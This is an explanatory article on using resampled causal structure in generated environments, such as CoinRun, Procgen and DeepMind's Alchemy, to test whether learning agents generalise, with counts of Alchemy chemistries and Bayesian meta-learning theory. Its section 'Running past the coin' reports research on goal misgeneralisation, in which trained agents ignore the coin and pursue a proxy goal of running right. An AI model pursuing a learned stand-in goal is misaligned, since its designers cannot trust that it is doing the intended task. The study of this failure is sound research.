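# Resampled causal structure in generated environments as a test of generalisation

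## Generated environments and what it means to generalise

Resampled causal structure is a design for testing systems that learn. Each time the test starts, a computer program draws a new set of hidden cause-and-effect rules under the same constraints. Memorising earlier sets doesn't help, but a system that has learned the constraints can work out each new set from a few experiments. The design comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Its best-analysed example is Alchemy, a video game that the AI company DeepMind released in 2021. The design tests for an old problem in the field, which is that learning systems often do very well on the tasks they practised but poorly on tasks that a person would call nearly identical.

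### Which switch works which lamp

A visitor to a borrowed house finds three unlabelled switches in the hall, where she can also see three lamps. At various times in the evening she wants one lamp or another on by itself. In reinforcement learning terms, she is the agent, meaning whatever observes an environment, chooses actions and may receive reward. Her actions are switch presses, and her observations are whether each lamp is on or off. Her policy is the rule by which she chooses her next action from what she has observed, whether or not she could state it. Reward is a number that the environment returns, here perhaps one point whenever the lamp she wants is the only one on. An episode is one complete play of the environment, here one evening in one house.

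She cannot see the wiring, so it is part of the hidden state, which is everything that affects events but does not appear in the agent's observations. The part that matters here can be drawn as a small causal graph, a diagram of what changes what, with an arrow from each switch to the lamp it controls.

Watching may not be enough to recover the graph. Suppose the owner always presses the left and middle switches together, and the kitchen and bedroom lamps always come on together. An onlooker can't tell which switch controls which lamp. Pressing the left switch alone would show which lamp it controls. An action like this, which sets one thing and leaves the rest as it was, is called an intervention.

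How many interventions she needs depends on what she already knows about wiring in general. If every switch works exactly one lamp and no two share a lamp, there are six possible wirings (3 × 2 × 1), and two presses identify the right one, since the last switch must work the remaining lamp. If two switches may work the same lamp, there are 27 possible wirings and she has to try all three switches. If one of the switches is a master switch that must be on before the others do anything, a visitor who has never seen such a house may press a working switch, see nothing happen, and wrongly conclude that it is dead.

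Researchers have used this household problem as a test almost unchanged. *Causal Induction from Visual Observations for Goal Directed Tasks* (2019) describes an environment in which an agent controls lights through an equal number of switches, sees the lights only through noisy images, and must infer the wiring before it can reach a goal. The wirings include the one-to-one, shared-lamp and master-switch cases. *Causal Structure Learning* (2020) uses the same testbed and adds a case in which one switch may control several lights.

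### Generators, training tasks and test tasks

One house is a poor test of generalisation because an agent that plays it often enough can remember which switch to press. The usual remedy is procedural generation, in which a program builds environments by sampling from rules. The program, together with its probabilities, is the generator, and the set of tasks it can produce, with the probability of each, is the task distribution. The method has spread well beyond games. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to produce research problems for AI systems that design learning algorithms.

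With a generator in hand, a researcher can train an agent on some tasks and test it on others that it has never met. This separation is routine elsewhere in machine learning but came late to reinforcement learning, where for years the standard practice was to test an agent on the very game it had trained on. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the set-up a compact form. A "context" is whatever picks out one task, such as a random seed or a list of settings. The environment draws a context at the start of the episode and may not change it until the episode ends, and the agent may or may not be able to see it. If R is the average total reward of a policy π, then

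generalisation gap(π) = R(π on training contexts) − R(π on test contexts).

A large gap between training and test scores means that the agent has overfitted to its training tasks. A small gap is harder to interpret because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, a policy that acts at random will also have a gap of roughly zero. They therefore want researchers to report the gap alongside the test score, never in place of it.

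### Four things that can differ at test

"New task" covers several quite different demands, and much of the confusion about generalisation comes from running them together.

The mildest change is to appearance and layout. The lamps have different shades and the switches are on another wall, but the left switch still controls the kitchen lamp. An agent that succeeds after this change has learned to recognise the lamps and switches when they look different or are in different places, rather than memorising a sequence of movements. Its success doesn't show that it could work out which switch controls which lamp, because the wiring never changed.

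A generator can also vary numerical parameters, such as how bright a lamp burns or how long it takes to light after a press, without changing the arrows of the causal graph. An agent can succeed with a policy crude or robust enough to work over the whole range, for instance by always waiting three seconds before judging a press. It can also estimate the delay from the first few presses and then act on the estimate. Both approaches may earn the same final score, so a tester who wants to tell them apart has to look at whether the agent's behaviour changes during the episode.

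If the causal graph itself changes, as when an electrician rewires a house, no fixed sequence of switch presses will reliably light the kitchen lamp. An agent that still lights it in clearly fewer presses than blind trying would take must have gathered information during the episode and used it.

Finally, the rules that generate the graphs can change. Suppose each switch controlled its own lamp in every training house, but two switches control the same lamp in the test house. An agent that learned the one-to-one constraint will press two switches, infer what the third does, and be wrong. Success would show that the agent can notice when a learned constraint no longer holds and fall back on more careful experiments. This is hard because an agent that has learned the old constraint better will be more confident in the wrong inference.

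The first three changes can all come from one generator, with training and test tasks drawn from the same distribution. The last requires a second generator, or at least a change to the first. Most existing environments make only the milder changes. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments under slightly different headings: variation in the starting state, in what the agent sees, in the dynamics (how actions change things) and in the reward. The starting state varied in 42 environments and the dynamics in only 19, and just one environment varied the dynamics alone. They explain that rearranging or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator whose laws can be adjusted. Even the count of 19 probably overstates how many environments vary causal structure, because "dynamics" covers both a change in friction and a complete rewiring of what causes what.

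### CoinRun and Procgen

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2018) introduced CoinRun, the environment that made the train-test split standard in reinforcement learning. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. A random seed completely determines each level. The program picks a difficulty from one to three, which influences the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear.

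Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and one more agent on a supply so large that almost every episode used a new level. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, and its network weights were fixed during the test. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent reached the coin, for a deeper network and for a simpler three-layer one.

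| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, held-out levels | Simpler network, held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 87.6 |
| New level each episode | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.0 |

When trained on 100 levels, the agent was almost perfect on those levels but failed a third of the time on new ones from the same generator. The better network made no difference with so few levels and helped only once the training set had enough variety. Generalisation was worse in a companion environment of random mazes, where agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. The gap did not close until the training set reached about 128,000 mazes.

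*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the same group's approach to a suite of sixteen games called Procgen, whose generators vary the layout of levels, the artwork, and where and when objects and enemies appear. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 training levels. In a further experiment, the researchers trained agents on the same levels in the same order in every episode, much as in a classic arcade game. The agents learned to complete the first several levels and looked competent, but when the researchers shuffled the order, test scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

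Both environments remain in use. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains agents on 200 levels each of CoinRun and other Procgen games and tests them on unseen levels. In *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), Moulin and Elbers trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on only 20 levels each, tested each agent on 500 new levels, and used simple statistics of its network weights to predict its test score. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.568, which accounts for about a third of the variation between agents. When they added the predicted score to the training objective, agents did better on unseen levels than those trained with the ordinary objective.

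Judging a CoinRun score requires knowing what an agent could get by luck, which few studies measure. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) measured it for eight Procgen games by running a policy that presses buttons at random on the same levels as the trained agents. In Procgen's easy version of CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 points, random play averaged 3.28 on held-out levels. Agents with a modest training budget averaged 5.72, which is clearly better than chance but much less impressive than it looks without that baseline. When the same agents always took their most probable action instead of sampling, they averaged 3.57, statistically indistinguishable from random play. In another game, Heist, longer training roughly doubled the reward on training levels relative to random play but left the held-out score at about chance. The gap between training and held-out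 scores widened because the agents got better at the training levels without learning anything that carried over to new ones.

All this concerns the mildest of the four kinds of change. The scenery and obstacles differ between CoinRun levels, but the right button always moves the character right, saws always kill it and coins always give a reward. An agent therefore has no new causal structure to discover in each level. Cobbe and colleagues also designed the Procgen games to need very little memory.

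### Running past the coin

CoinRun scores have a second problem, which would remain even if every study reported chance levels. The standard game's generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, in both training and held-out levels. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" therefore earn the same reward on every level, so a score of 98% does not show which of the two an agent has learned.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents dodged enemies and jumped gaps as skilfully as before, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it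 from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. To check whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right, they made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going.

A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily an ordinary score could have hidden this by suggesting partial success. A trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a script that only moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50%. The coin was often in the way, and the trained agent's small advantage may only reflect its skill at staying alive.

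Breaking the coincidence during training remedies this, though it is unclear how often it must be broken. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In simpler grid mazes, however, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, needed to break the coincidence in about 10% of training levels in two environments and 1% in a third.

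They also argue that rare exceptions may not help. Rewards are scaled so that the best possible result on any level is at most 1, and α is the share of training levels on which the true goal and its stand-in call for different behaviour. An agent that pursues the stand-in loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the others, so on average it falls short of the best possible agent by at most α. In practice, training stops within some distance ε of the optimum, so if α is no larger than ε, the training objective doesn't rule this agent out. They propose that the training program seek out levels on which the agent falls furthest short of what was achievable, since those levels expose a wrong goal. This worked at lower values of α than ordinary training did, though not in every case.

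In any test built on a generator, an agent may come to rely on anything the generator holds fixed, including things the designer never intended it to learn. In CoinRun, the agent came to rely on the coin's fixed position. A designer can use this tendency by varying everything the agent should not rely on and holding fixed only what it is supposed to learn.

### Learning on two timescales

Applying that to causal graphs requires the agent to learn something during the test episode itself. This is the subject of meta-learning, which means learning across many tasks in a way that makes each new one quicker to learn. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a fast inner loop, which adapts to a single task, and a slow outer loop, which improves that adaptation over a great many tasks. In the lamp example, the outer loop would run over thousands of houses and teach the agent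 that each switch works one lamp and that pressing switches one at a time is informative. The inner loop would take a minute or two in one hall, where the agent would learn that house's wiring.

A network can learn during a test even though its weights are frozen. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains the usual arrangement. The agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly shapes the weights until they implement a learning procedure that runs in the network's changing activity. During the test, that activity can still record that the left switch lit the kitchen lamp and guide the next press accordingly. A lamp agent cannot learn the wiring without remembering its last press, whereas a CoinRun agent can get by on little more than the current picture.

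*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) uses procedural generation to create new tasks by redrawing the causal structure at the start of each episode, while keeping the regularities that govern all such structures the same. Suppose each house has three switches, each wired to a different one of three lamps. An agent that has memorised one wiring will find it correct in one new house out of six, and on average it will match one switch in three to the right lamp, which is no better than guessing. An agent that has learned the one-to-one constraint can work out the wiring in any house with two presses, including houses whose wiring it has never met.

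The argument rests on two conditions. First, there must be too many causal graphs to store. An agent could memorise a list of six wirings and rule them out one by one, and it would then be hard to tell whether it knew the constraint or only the list. Eight switches already allow 40,320 one-to-one wirings, and a tester can hold some of them out of training. Second, an agent must not be able to get the reward by pressing switches blindly until the right lamp comes on. If both conditions hold and the causal graph changes every episode, remembering any one graph is useless, and the agent can carry over only a way of discovering the graph it is in.

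## How Alchemy changes its causal graph and keeps its rules

In Alchemy, a hidden causal graph determines how potions affect stones. The player has three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone into a potion may change the stone's appearance and value, and dropping the stone into the cauldron earns its current value in points. The potions' effects change between episodes, and the player has to discover them by trying the potions.

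### Stones, potions and trials

Stones differ in size, colour and shape, and each has a marker whose brightness shows its value, which is −3, −1, +1 or +15. Potions come in six colours, and touching a stone uses a potion up, whether or not the stone changes. Only stones in the cauldron count towards the score, so the player can leave a stone with a negative value on the table without losing points. Since 15 is so much more than 1, nearly all of a good score comes from stones the player has brought to the top value.

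An episode lasts ten trials. Each trial starts with three new stones and twelve new potions in new positions, but the hidden rules stay the same throughout the episode. A player who learns in the first trial what the red potion does can use that knowledge in the other nine. The full set of hidden rules, which Wang and colleagues call a chemistry, determines which stone appearances can occur, what each is worth, and what every potion does to every stone.

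Alchemy has a 3D version and a symbolic version. In the 3D version, the agent sees the table from a first-person viewpoint in images of 96 by 72 pixels. It also receives readings from its hand, such as the force on it and whether it is gripping anything. It has to move around, pick up a stone and bring it to a potion, and each trial lasts sixty seconds, or 1,800 frames. In the symbolic version, the agent receives a list of features instead. At each step, it names a stone and a container (one of the potions or the cauldron) or does nothing, which makes 40 possible actions. A trial allows 20 steps, and the agent needs only 15 to use every potion and deposit every stone. Both versions draw their chemistries from the same generator, so an agent that does badly in 3D and well in the symbolic version has trouble with seeing and moving rather than with working out the rules.

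### Five regularities

Wang and colleagues list five invariances, the regularities that hold in every episode.

Within an episode, stones that look the same have the same value and respond in the same way to potions, and potions of the same colour have the same effects. These effects are deterministic, so a player who has seen what a red potion does to a small blue round stone never needs to repeat the experiment. Using this regularity alone, a player could fill in a table with a row for each kind of stone and a column for each potion colour. The other four regularities relate the entries of the table to one another.

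Only eight stone appearances can occur in any one episode, and they correspond to the corners of a cube. Potions move stones along the cube's edges, so a stone can become one of at most three others after a single potion. In the simplest chemistries, the cube's three directions are size, colour and shape, and a potion that has an effect changes exactly one of these features.

Each potion colour moves stones in only one direction, along parallel edges. AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, give the example of a red potion that turns a large blue round stone pointy. A player who sees this learns something about all eight stones, because red can only move stones from round to pointy. The player should therefore never use red on a pointy stone, whatever its size or colour.

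Potion colours form three fixed pairs with opposite effects: red and green, yellow and orange, and pink and turquoise. The effect of red varies between episodes, but green always reverses it. An agent can learn the pairs over many episodes and keep using them, but it has to work out the effects again in each new episode.

Finally, some edges of the cube may be missing. For instance, the potion that makes stones large might work only on blue ones. To enlarge a small purple stone, the player may then have to turn it blue first, even if blue is worth less. The missing edges follow their own rules, which always leave a route from any stone to any other.

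Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022) point out in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that each of these constraints lets an agent quickly rule out possible causal links. How much time this saves depends on the exact form of the rules.

### The cube in coordinates

Each stone has a hidden state c = (x, y, z), in which every coordinate is either −1 or +1. The eight possible states are the corners of a cube. The value of a stone is

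R(c) = 15 if x + y + z = 3, and otherwise R(c) = x + y + z.

One corner is therefore worth 15, its three neighbours 1 each, the next three corners −1 each, and the corner diagonally opposite the best one −3. This layout never changes. On a full cube, a stone needs one potion for each of its coordinates that equals −1 to reach the best corner.

A potion's effect p is a step of one unit, forwards or backwards, along one of the three axes, for example (1, 0, 0) or (0, −1, 0). Applying it changes the stone by the rule

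c → c + 2p if the causal graph contains an edge between c and c + 2p, and otherwise c stays as it is.

If a stone is at (−1, 1, 1) and the potion's effect is (1, 0, 0), adding twice the effect moves the stone to (1, 1, 1) and raises its value from 1 to 15. A second potion of the same colour would take the stone to (3, 1, 1), which isn't a corner of the cube, so nothing happens. On a full cube, each potion colour works on half of the stones.

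The player sees neither c nor p. What a stone looks like depends on the stone map, which Wang and colleagues write as

S(c) = S_rotate S_reflect c.

The reflection sets the direction of each axis independently, so large stones may be worth more than small ones in one episode and less in another. The rotation either leaves the cube unchanged or turns it by 45 degrees about one of the three axes and rescales it. In an unrotated cube, every feature has two possible values, such as small and large. A rotation about the z axis changes the four combinations of x and y from (±1, ±1) to (0, ±1) and (±1, 0), where 0 stands for a middle value such as medium size.

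Rotation makes the potions harder to interpret, because a step along one edge of the cube can change two visible features at once. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, show a chemistry in which the yellow potion changes both the roundness and the size of a stone by one level, while the pink potion changes neither but turns the stone from pink to blue, skipping violet. A player who assumes that each potion changes one feature will misread such an episode.

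The value markers can reveal much of the stone map before the player touches anything. Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, built a text version of Alchemy in which each feature has only two values. In one episode they print, the three starting stones are small purple pointy (worth −1), small blue pointy (worth 1) and large purple pointy (worth 1). Making the first stone either blue or large would raise its value, so purple and small must both be at the −1 end of their axes. A stone worth −1 has exactly one coordinate at +1, so pointy must be at the +1 end. The best stone in this episode is therefore large, blue and pointy, although none of the starting stones has all three features. A player who knows the value rule can work this out without using a potion, and then only has to identify the potions.

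The potion map links potion effects to colours:

P(p) = P_reflect P_permute p.

The permutation determines which pair of colours acts along which axis, and the reflection determines which colour in each pair moves stones in which direction. A fixed table then turns the result into a colour and keeps red opposite green in every episode.

The generator removes edges by adding preconditions, which let stones move along one axis only if their coordinate on another axis has a certain value. Suppose that x can change only where y = −1. The stone at (−1, 1, 1), which is one potion away from 15 on a full cube, now needs three. The player has to lower y, which cuts the stone's value to −1, then raise x, then raise y again.

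More preconditions can make the detour much longer. Suppose x can change only where y = −1 and z = 1, and y can change only where z = −1. The same stone then has only one route to the top. It takes seven potions and passes through all six remaining corners, including the one worth −3. An agent that prefers potions that raise a stone's value would never find it.

### Where 167,424 chemistries come from

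A chemistry combines a causal graph, a potion map and a stone map. According to the appendix to *Alchemy*, there are 109 possible graphs, and none needs more than three preconditions. The appendix doesn't break down the total by number of preconditions, but the graphs in each group can be counted by hand.

With no preconditions, there is one graph, the full cube. A single precondition restricts changes along one of three axes to stones with a particular value on another axis. There are two other axes to choose from and two values on each, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 graphs. There are 66 pairs of these preconditions, but 18 of them cut some stones off from the rest. Six remove every edge along one axis. The other twelve make two axes depend on each other, so stones with the wrong value on both can change neither. That leaves 48 graphs with two preconditions.

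With three preconditions, only one pattern keeps the cube connected. One axis depends on both of the others, the second depends only on the third, and the third depends on neither. There are six ways to assign the axes to these roles and eight ways to set the three required values, which makes another 48 graphs. Each has seven edges, the fewest that can connect eight corners, so a fourth precondition would always disconnect part of the cube.

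| Preconditions | Edges left, out of 12 | Number of graphs | Probability of each graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 1/48 |
| 2 | 8 or 9 | 48 | 1/192 |
| 3 | 7 | 48 | 1/192 |

The total number of causal graphs is 1 + 12 + 48 + 48 = 109, which agrees with the appendix. There are 3! = 6 ways to assign colour pairs to axes and 2³ = 8 ways to set the directions, which gives 48 potion maps. The four rotation options and eight reflections give 32 stone maps. Multiplying the three counts gives 109 × 48 × 32 = 167,424, the number Wang and colleagues report.

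The appendix's written definition of a chemistry leaves out the stone reflection, although the equations and the accompanying diagram include it. A reader who follows the written definition would miss a factor of eight and get a total of only 20,928. Saha and colleagues, who work only with full cubes, count 1,571 such chemistries, slightly more than the 48 × 32 = 1,536 that the appendix implies. The reason for the difference is unclear.

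New stones and potions further increase the number of possible trials. Three stones drawn from eight appearances make 120 combinations, and twelve potions drawn from six colours make 6,188. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by the number of chemistries gives about 124 billion ways for a trial to start, not counting variation in positions and lighting.

The chemistries are not equally likely, however. The generator first picks the number of preconditions, from zero to three with equal probability, and then picks a graph with that many. The full cube therefore appears in a quarter of episodes, and a given chemistry with a full cube is 48 times as likely as a given chemistry with two or three preconditions. An agent could do reasonably well on average while handling missing edges badly.

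Rotation matters less to published scores than one would expect from the equations. DeepMind's introductory code example loads a level with both rotation and random missing edges, but AlKhamissi and colleagues report that none of the 1,000 episodes in the benchmark's fixed evaluation set has a rotated cube. Without rotation, the number of possible chemistries falls to 109 × 48 × 8 = 41,856. That is still far too many to learn one at a time, but scores on this set don't show whether an agent can cope with potions that change two features at once.

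### Working out the potions

Knowing the regularities leaves the player with less to find out. For example, if the cube is full and unrotated and the player knows both facts, the player can see what every stone looks like and only has to find out which colour has which effect.

A player that knows which potion colours form opposite pairs starts with 3! × 2³ = 48 possible assignments of effects to colours. A player that knows only that the six colours have six different effects starts with 6! = 720. Knowing the pairs therefore reduces the possibilities by a factor of 15 before the first experiment.

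Now the player dips a stone into a red potion. Red is equally likely to have any of the six effects. Three of them would move this stone to a neighbouring corner, and the other three would take it outside the cube, so the stone visibly changes half of the time. If it changes, the player knows what red does and, because the two are paired, what green does. Two pairs remain, with 2! × 2² = 8 possible assignments. If nothing happens, the player has ruled out three of red's six possible effects, and 24 of the 48 assignments remain.

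Information theory measures this progress in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Going from 48 to 8 gains log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, and going from 48 to 24 gains exactly 1 bit. The average is about 1.79 bits. Identifying all the potions takes log₂ 48, or about 5.58 bits.

A potion that has no effect still gives the player information. If red did nothing, it must point out of the cube from this corner, so green must point inwards. The player can then dip the same stone into a green potion, certain that it will change and show which axis the pair controls. The first two pairs each take one or two potions to identify. The third pair can only act along the remaining axis, so a single potion settles its direction whether or not the stone changes. If the colours it needs are available, the player can identify all six potions in three to five experiments, or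 four on average. A player that doesn't know the pairs needs at least five, because it can infer only the last colour by elimination.

A learner that knows only the first of the five regularities has much more to learn. It has to record what each of six colours does to each of eight stones, which makes 48 separate facts. (The number of potion maps is also 48, but only by coincidence.) If it thinks each stone might turn into any of the other seven or stay as it is, there are 8⁴⁸ possible tables, or 144 bits of uncertainty.

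| What the learner knows | Possibilities at the start | After a visible change | After no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the rules, including the pairs | 48 (5.58 bits) | 8 (3 bits) | 24 (4.58 bits) |
| All the rules except the pairs | 720 (9.49 bits) | 120 (6.91 bits) | 360 (8.49 bits) |
| Only that the same stone and colour always give the same result | 8⁴⁸ (144 bits) | 8⁴⁷ (141 bits) | 8⁴⁷ (141 bits) |

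By this measure, the table-filling learner gains the most from its first potion, 3 bits, because it had no reason to favour any outcome. But it has learned about only one combination of stone and colour, and 47 entries are still blank. Filling the whole table would take at least 48 potions, which is all the potions in four trials. In practice it would take more, since the stones and potions available rarely offer the missing combinations. The informed player can finish learning within the first trial and spend the other nine making valuable stones.

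In the real game, a little over three quarters of the cube's edges are present on average across the generator's graphs, so the first potion changes a stone about 39% of the time instead of 50%. When nothing happens, there is about an 18% chance that the potion points the right way but the edge is missing. Trying the opposite colour still helps, but it no longer guarantees a change. If both red and green fail on the same stone, the player knows that an edge is missing there, since one of the two must point towards a neighbouring corner. With the graph, potion map and stone map unknown, the player has about 16.3 bits to discover under the full generator. The value markers provide some of those bits without the player having to use a potion.

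### Three reference agents

Because the generator's rules and probabilities are known exactly, Wang and colleagues could write three agents by hand to show how performance depends on how much an agent knows. None of them learns from training.

The ideal observer knows the generator but not the current chemistry. Its belief state assigns a probability to every possible chemistry, and it rules out those that conflict with what it has seen. Before each move, it considers dipping each remaining stone into each remaining potion or dropping the stone into the cauldron. For each potion, it works out the possible results and their probabilities, updates a copy of its beliefs for each result, and repeats the calculation from there through to the end of the trial. It then makes the move with the highest expected score. The theory behind such agents applies well beyond Alchemy, but here the search is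 small enough for a computer to complete, at least within one trial.

The oracle receives the current chemistry from the start, so it only has to search for the sequence of moves that earns the most from the available stones and potions.

The random heuristic uses no information about the generator or the chemistry and keeps no record of what each potion did. It picks a stone at random and dips it into randomly chosen potions until the marker shows 15, then deposits it and starts on another. When the potions run out, it deposits any stones with a positive value.

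The first column of scores below comes from Wang and colleagues, who averaged over 1,000 episodes. The second comes from AlKhamissi and colleagues, who separated out the episodes with no missing edges.

| Agent | Mean score per episode | Mean score with a full cube |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 ± 1.5 | not reported |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 ± 1.6 | 313.3 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 ± 1.5 | 172.1 |

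Even the oracle scores far less than 450, the total for thirty stones at 15 points each, because the twelve potions in a trial often don't include the colours required for its stones. Missing edges make this worse by lengthening the routes.

The ideal observer isn't strictly optimal, despite its name. It plans only to the end of the current trial, so it places no value on information that would help only in later trials. Suppose the last stone on the table is worth −3 and the last potion is of an untested colour. The potion can raise the stone to −1 at best, which still isn't worth depositing. The ideal observer assigns the same value to trying the potion and stopping. An agent planning for the whole episode would try it, because doing so loses no reward and the result could help in later trials.

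Wang and colleagues acknowledge the limit, explaining that planning over all ten trials would take too much computation and that one trial usually narrows down the chemistry so far that looking further ahead would gain little. The oracle's score supports the second point. Once the chemistry is known, nothing that happens in one trial affects the next, so the oracle loses no points by planning one trial at a time, and its average score is an upper bound. The ideal observer comes within about 4 points of that bound, so even a perfect long-range planner could improve on it by only about 1.4%, allowing for sampling error.

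The random heuristic's score is more troublesome. Trying potions at random should not score well in such a test, yet an agent with no memory gets 51% of the ideal observer's score this way. It can because every stone displays its own value, which tells the agent when to stop, and because twelve potions give it many chances to improve a stone by luck. An agent could therefore collect well over a hundred points per episode without learning anything about chemistries, so only the 139-point gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer measures what Alchemy was built to test.

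## Theory: what an agent can learn from what stays the same

Alchemy's ideal observer beats the random heuristic by 139 points because its programmers gave it the generator's rules and probabilities. A trained agent has to learn these from experience. Bayesian statistics describes what such an agent would need to learn, and several theorems relate how well an agent performs to what it must know.

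### Two levels of learning

Let θ (theta) stand for everything the generator draws at the start of an episode and then keeps fixed. In the house with three switches, θ is the wiring, and in Alchemy it is the chemistry. The generator draws each θ with probability p(θ). As the agent acts, it collects a history h of actions and their results, and Bayes' rule turns p(θ) into the agent's belief state:

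p(θ | h) = p(h | θ) p(θ) / p(h).

Here p(h | θ) is the probability of seeing those results if the rules were θ, and dividing by p(h) makes the probabilities add up to one.

Wang and colleagues describe the slow and fast loops of meta-learning as two levels of inference. The slow loop infers the structure of p(θ), and the fast loop infers the particular θ, which is the only inference the ideal observer makes.

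An invariance is a restriction on p(θ). If each switch controls a different lamp, p(θ) is zero for 21 of the 27 conceivable wirings. Alchemy's fixed colour pairs rule out all but 48 of the 720 ways to assign effects to potions. A regularity can also make some values of θ more likely without ruling out the others. The full cube appears in a quarter of Alchemy episodes, so an agent that has learned p(θ) initially assigns it a much higher probability than any other single graph.

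Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give a bound that shows what this knowledge is worth. A Bayesian predictor assigns a sequence of observations x the probability P(x) = Σ p(θ) P(x | θ), summing over all θ. The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, including the term for the true rules θ*. Taking logarithms gives

log₂ P(x | θ*) − log₂ P(x) ≤ −log₂ p(θ*).

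The left-hand side is the predictor's total penalty, in bits, for starting without the rules. It can't exceed the right-hand side, however long the sequence is. A predictor restricted to one-to-one wirings loses at most log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, in any house. One that assigns equal probability to all 27 wirings can lose up to 4.75 bits.

If p(θ*) is zero, the bound is infinite. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so no amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at zero. An agent that has fully learned the one-to-one constraint faces this problem when it enters a house where two switches share a lamp. Ortega and colleagues assume that the true θ is always among the hypotheses, which holds as long as the test uses the training generator.

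### When training produces a Bayesian agent

An agent can learn to behave like this without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. Ortega and colleagues consider a network that predicts sequences and is scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. They show that the predictor with the lowest average loss over p(θ) is the Bayesian mixture P(x).

For example, in the houses, consider the training episodes where the agent pressed the left switch first and the kitchen lamp came on. The middle switch works the bedroom lamp in half of these episodes and the third lamp in the other half. To minimise its loss, the network must give each outcome a probability of one half, which is also the answer from Bayes' rule. Because the generator produces episodes in the right proportions, the network can learn this answer without explicitly calculating a belief state.

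For an agent that acts, the corresponding ideal is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest average total reward over p(θ). An agent following this policy experiments only when the information is likely to add more reward later in the episode than the agent loses by experimenting.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested whether real networks reach this ideal in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They used 14 small tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten, a recurrent network predicted the next draw from a distribution with unknown parameters, such as a biased coin. In the other four, it chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode had new parameters and lasted 20 steps. Across ten training runs per task, the trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the optimal ones.

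Mikulik and colleagues also compared what the agents stored. An agent can predict a coin optimally by remembering only how many heads and tails have come up. The researchers trained one network to translate the recurrent network's internal state into the Bayesian agent's state, and another to translate in the opposite direction. The first translation worked well and the second less so. They suspect that the recurrent network keeps unnecessary detail, such as whether the heads came before or after the tails. This internal evidence is weaker than the match in behaviour, because in the slot-machine tasks the states of untrained networks often matched the Bayesian agent's about as closely.

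Mikulik and colleagues say the result holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. They warn that either condition may fail in more complex tasks. Alchemy could well be such a case, because an agent needs the equivalent of a belief state over 167,424 chemistries and has to plan with three stones and twelve potions. The regularities allow a far more compact representation than a list, but the agent has to discover it in training. Training could also stall at a policy like the random heuristic, which already earns half of the ideal observer's score.

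Even an agent that meets both conditions is optimal only for the p(θ) it trained on. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known. They have no separate response to situations their training never covered. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents behave differently when they recognise that they lack knowledge, and reports that the changes work in basic decision-making experiments.

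### What a finite training set leaves open

The argument for Bayes-optimality averages over p(θ), but an agent trains only on the values of θ in its training set. If that set contains four of the six one-to-one wirings and replays them for thousands of episodes, the agent might conclude that any one-to-one wiring is possible, or that only these four exist. The first hypothesis gives each episode's wiring a probability of 1/6, and the second gives it 1/4. Each episode therefore favours the second hypothesis by a factor of 1.5, and after 100 episodes the odds have shifted by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. A statistician who knew about the replays would count four observations instead of thousands, but ordinary training doesn't correct for replays.

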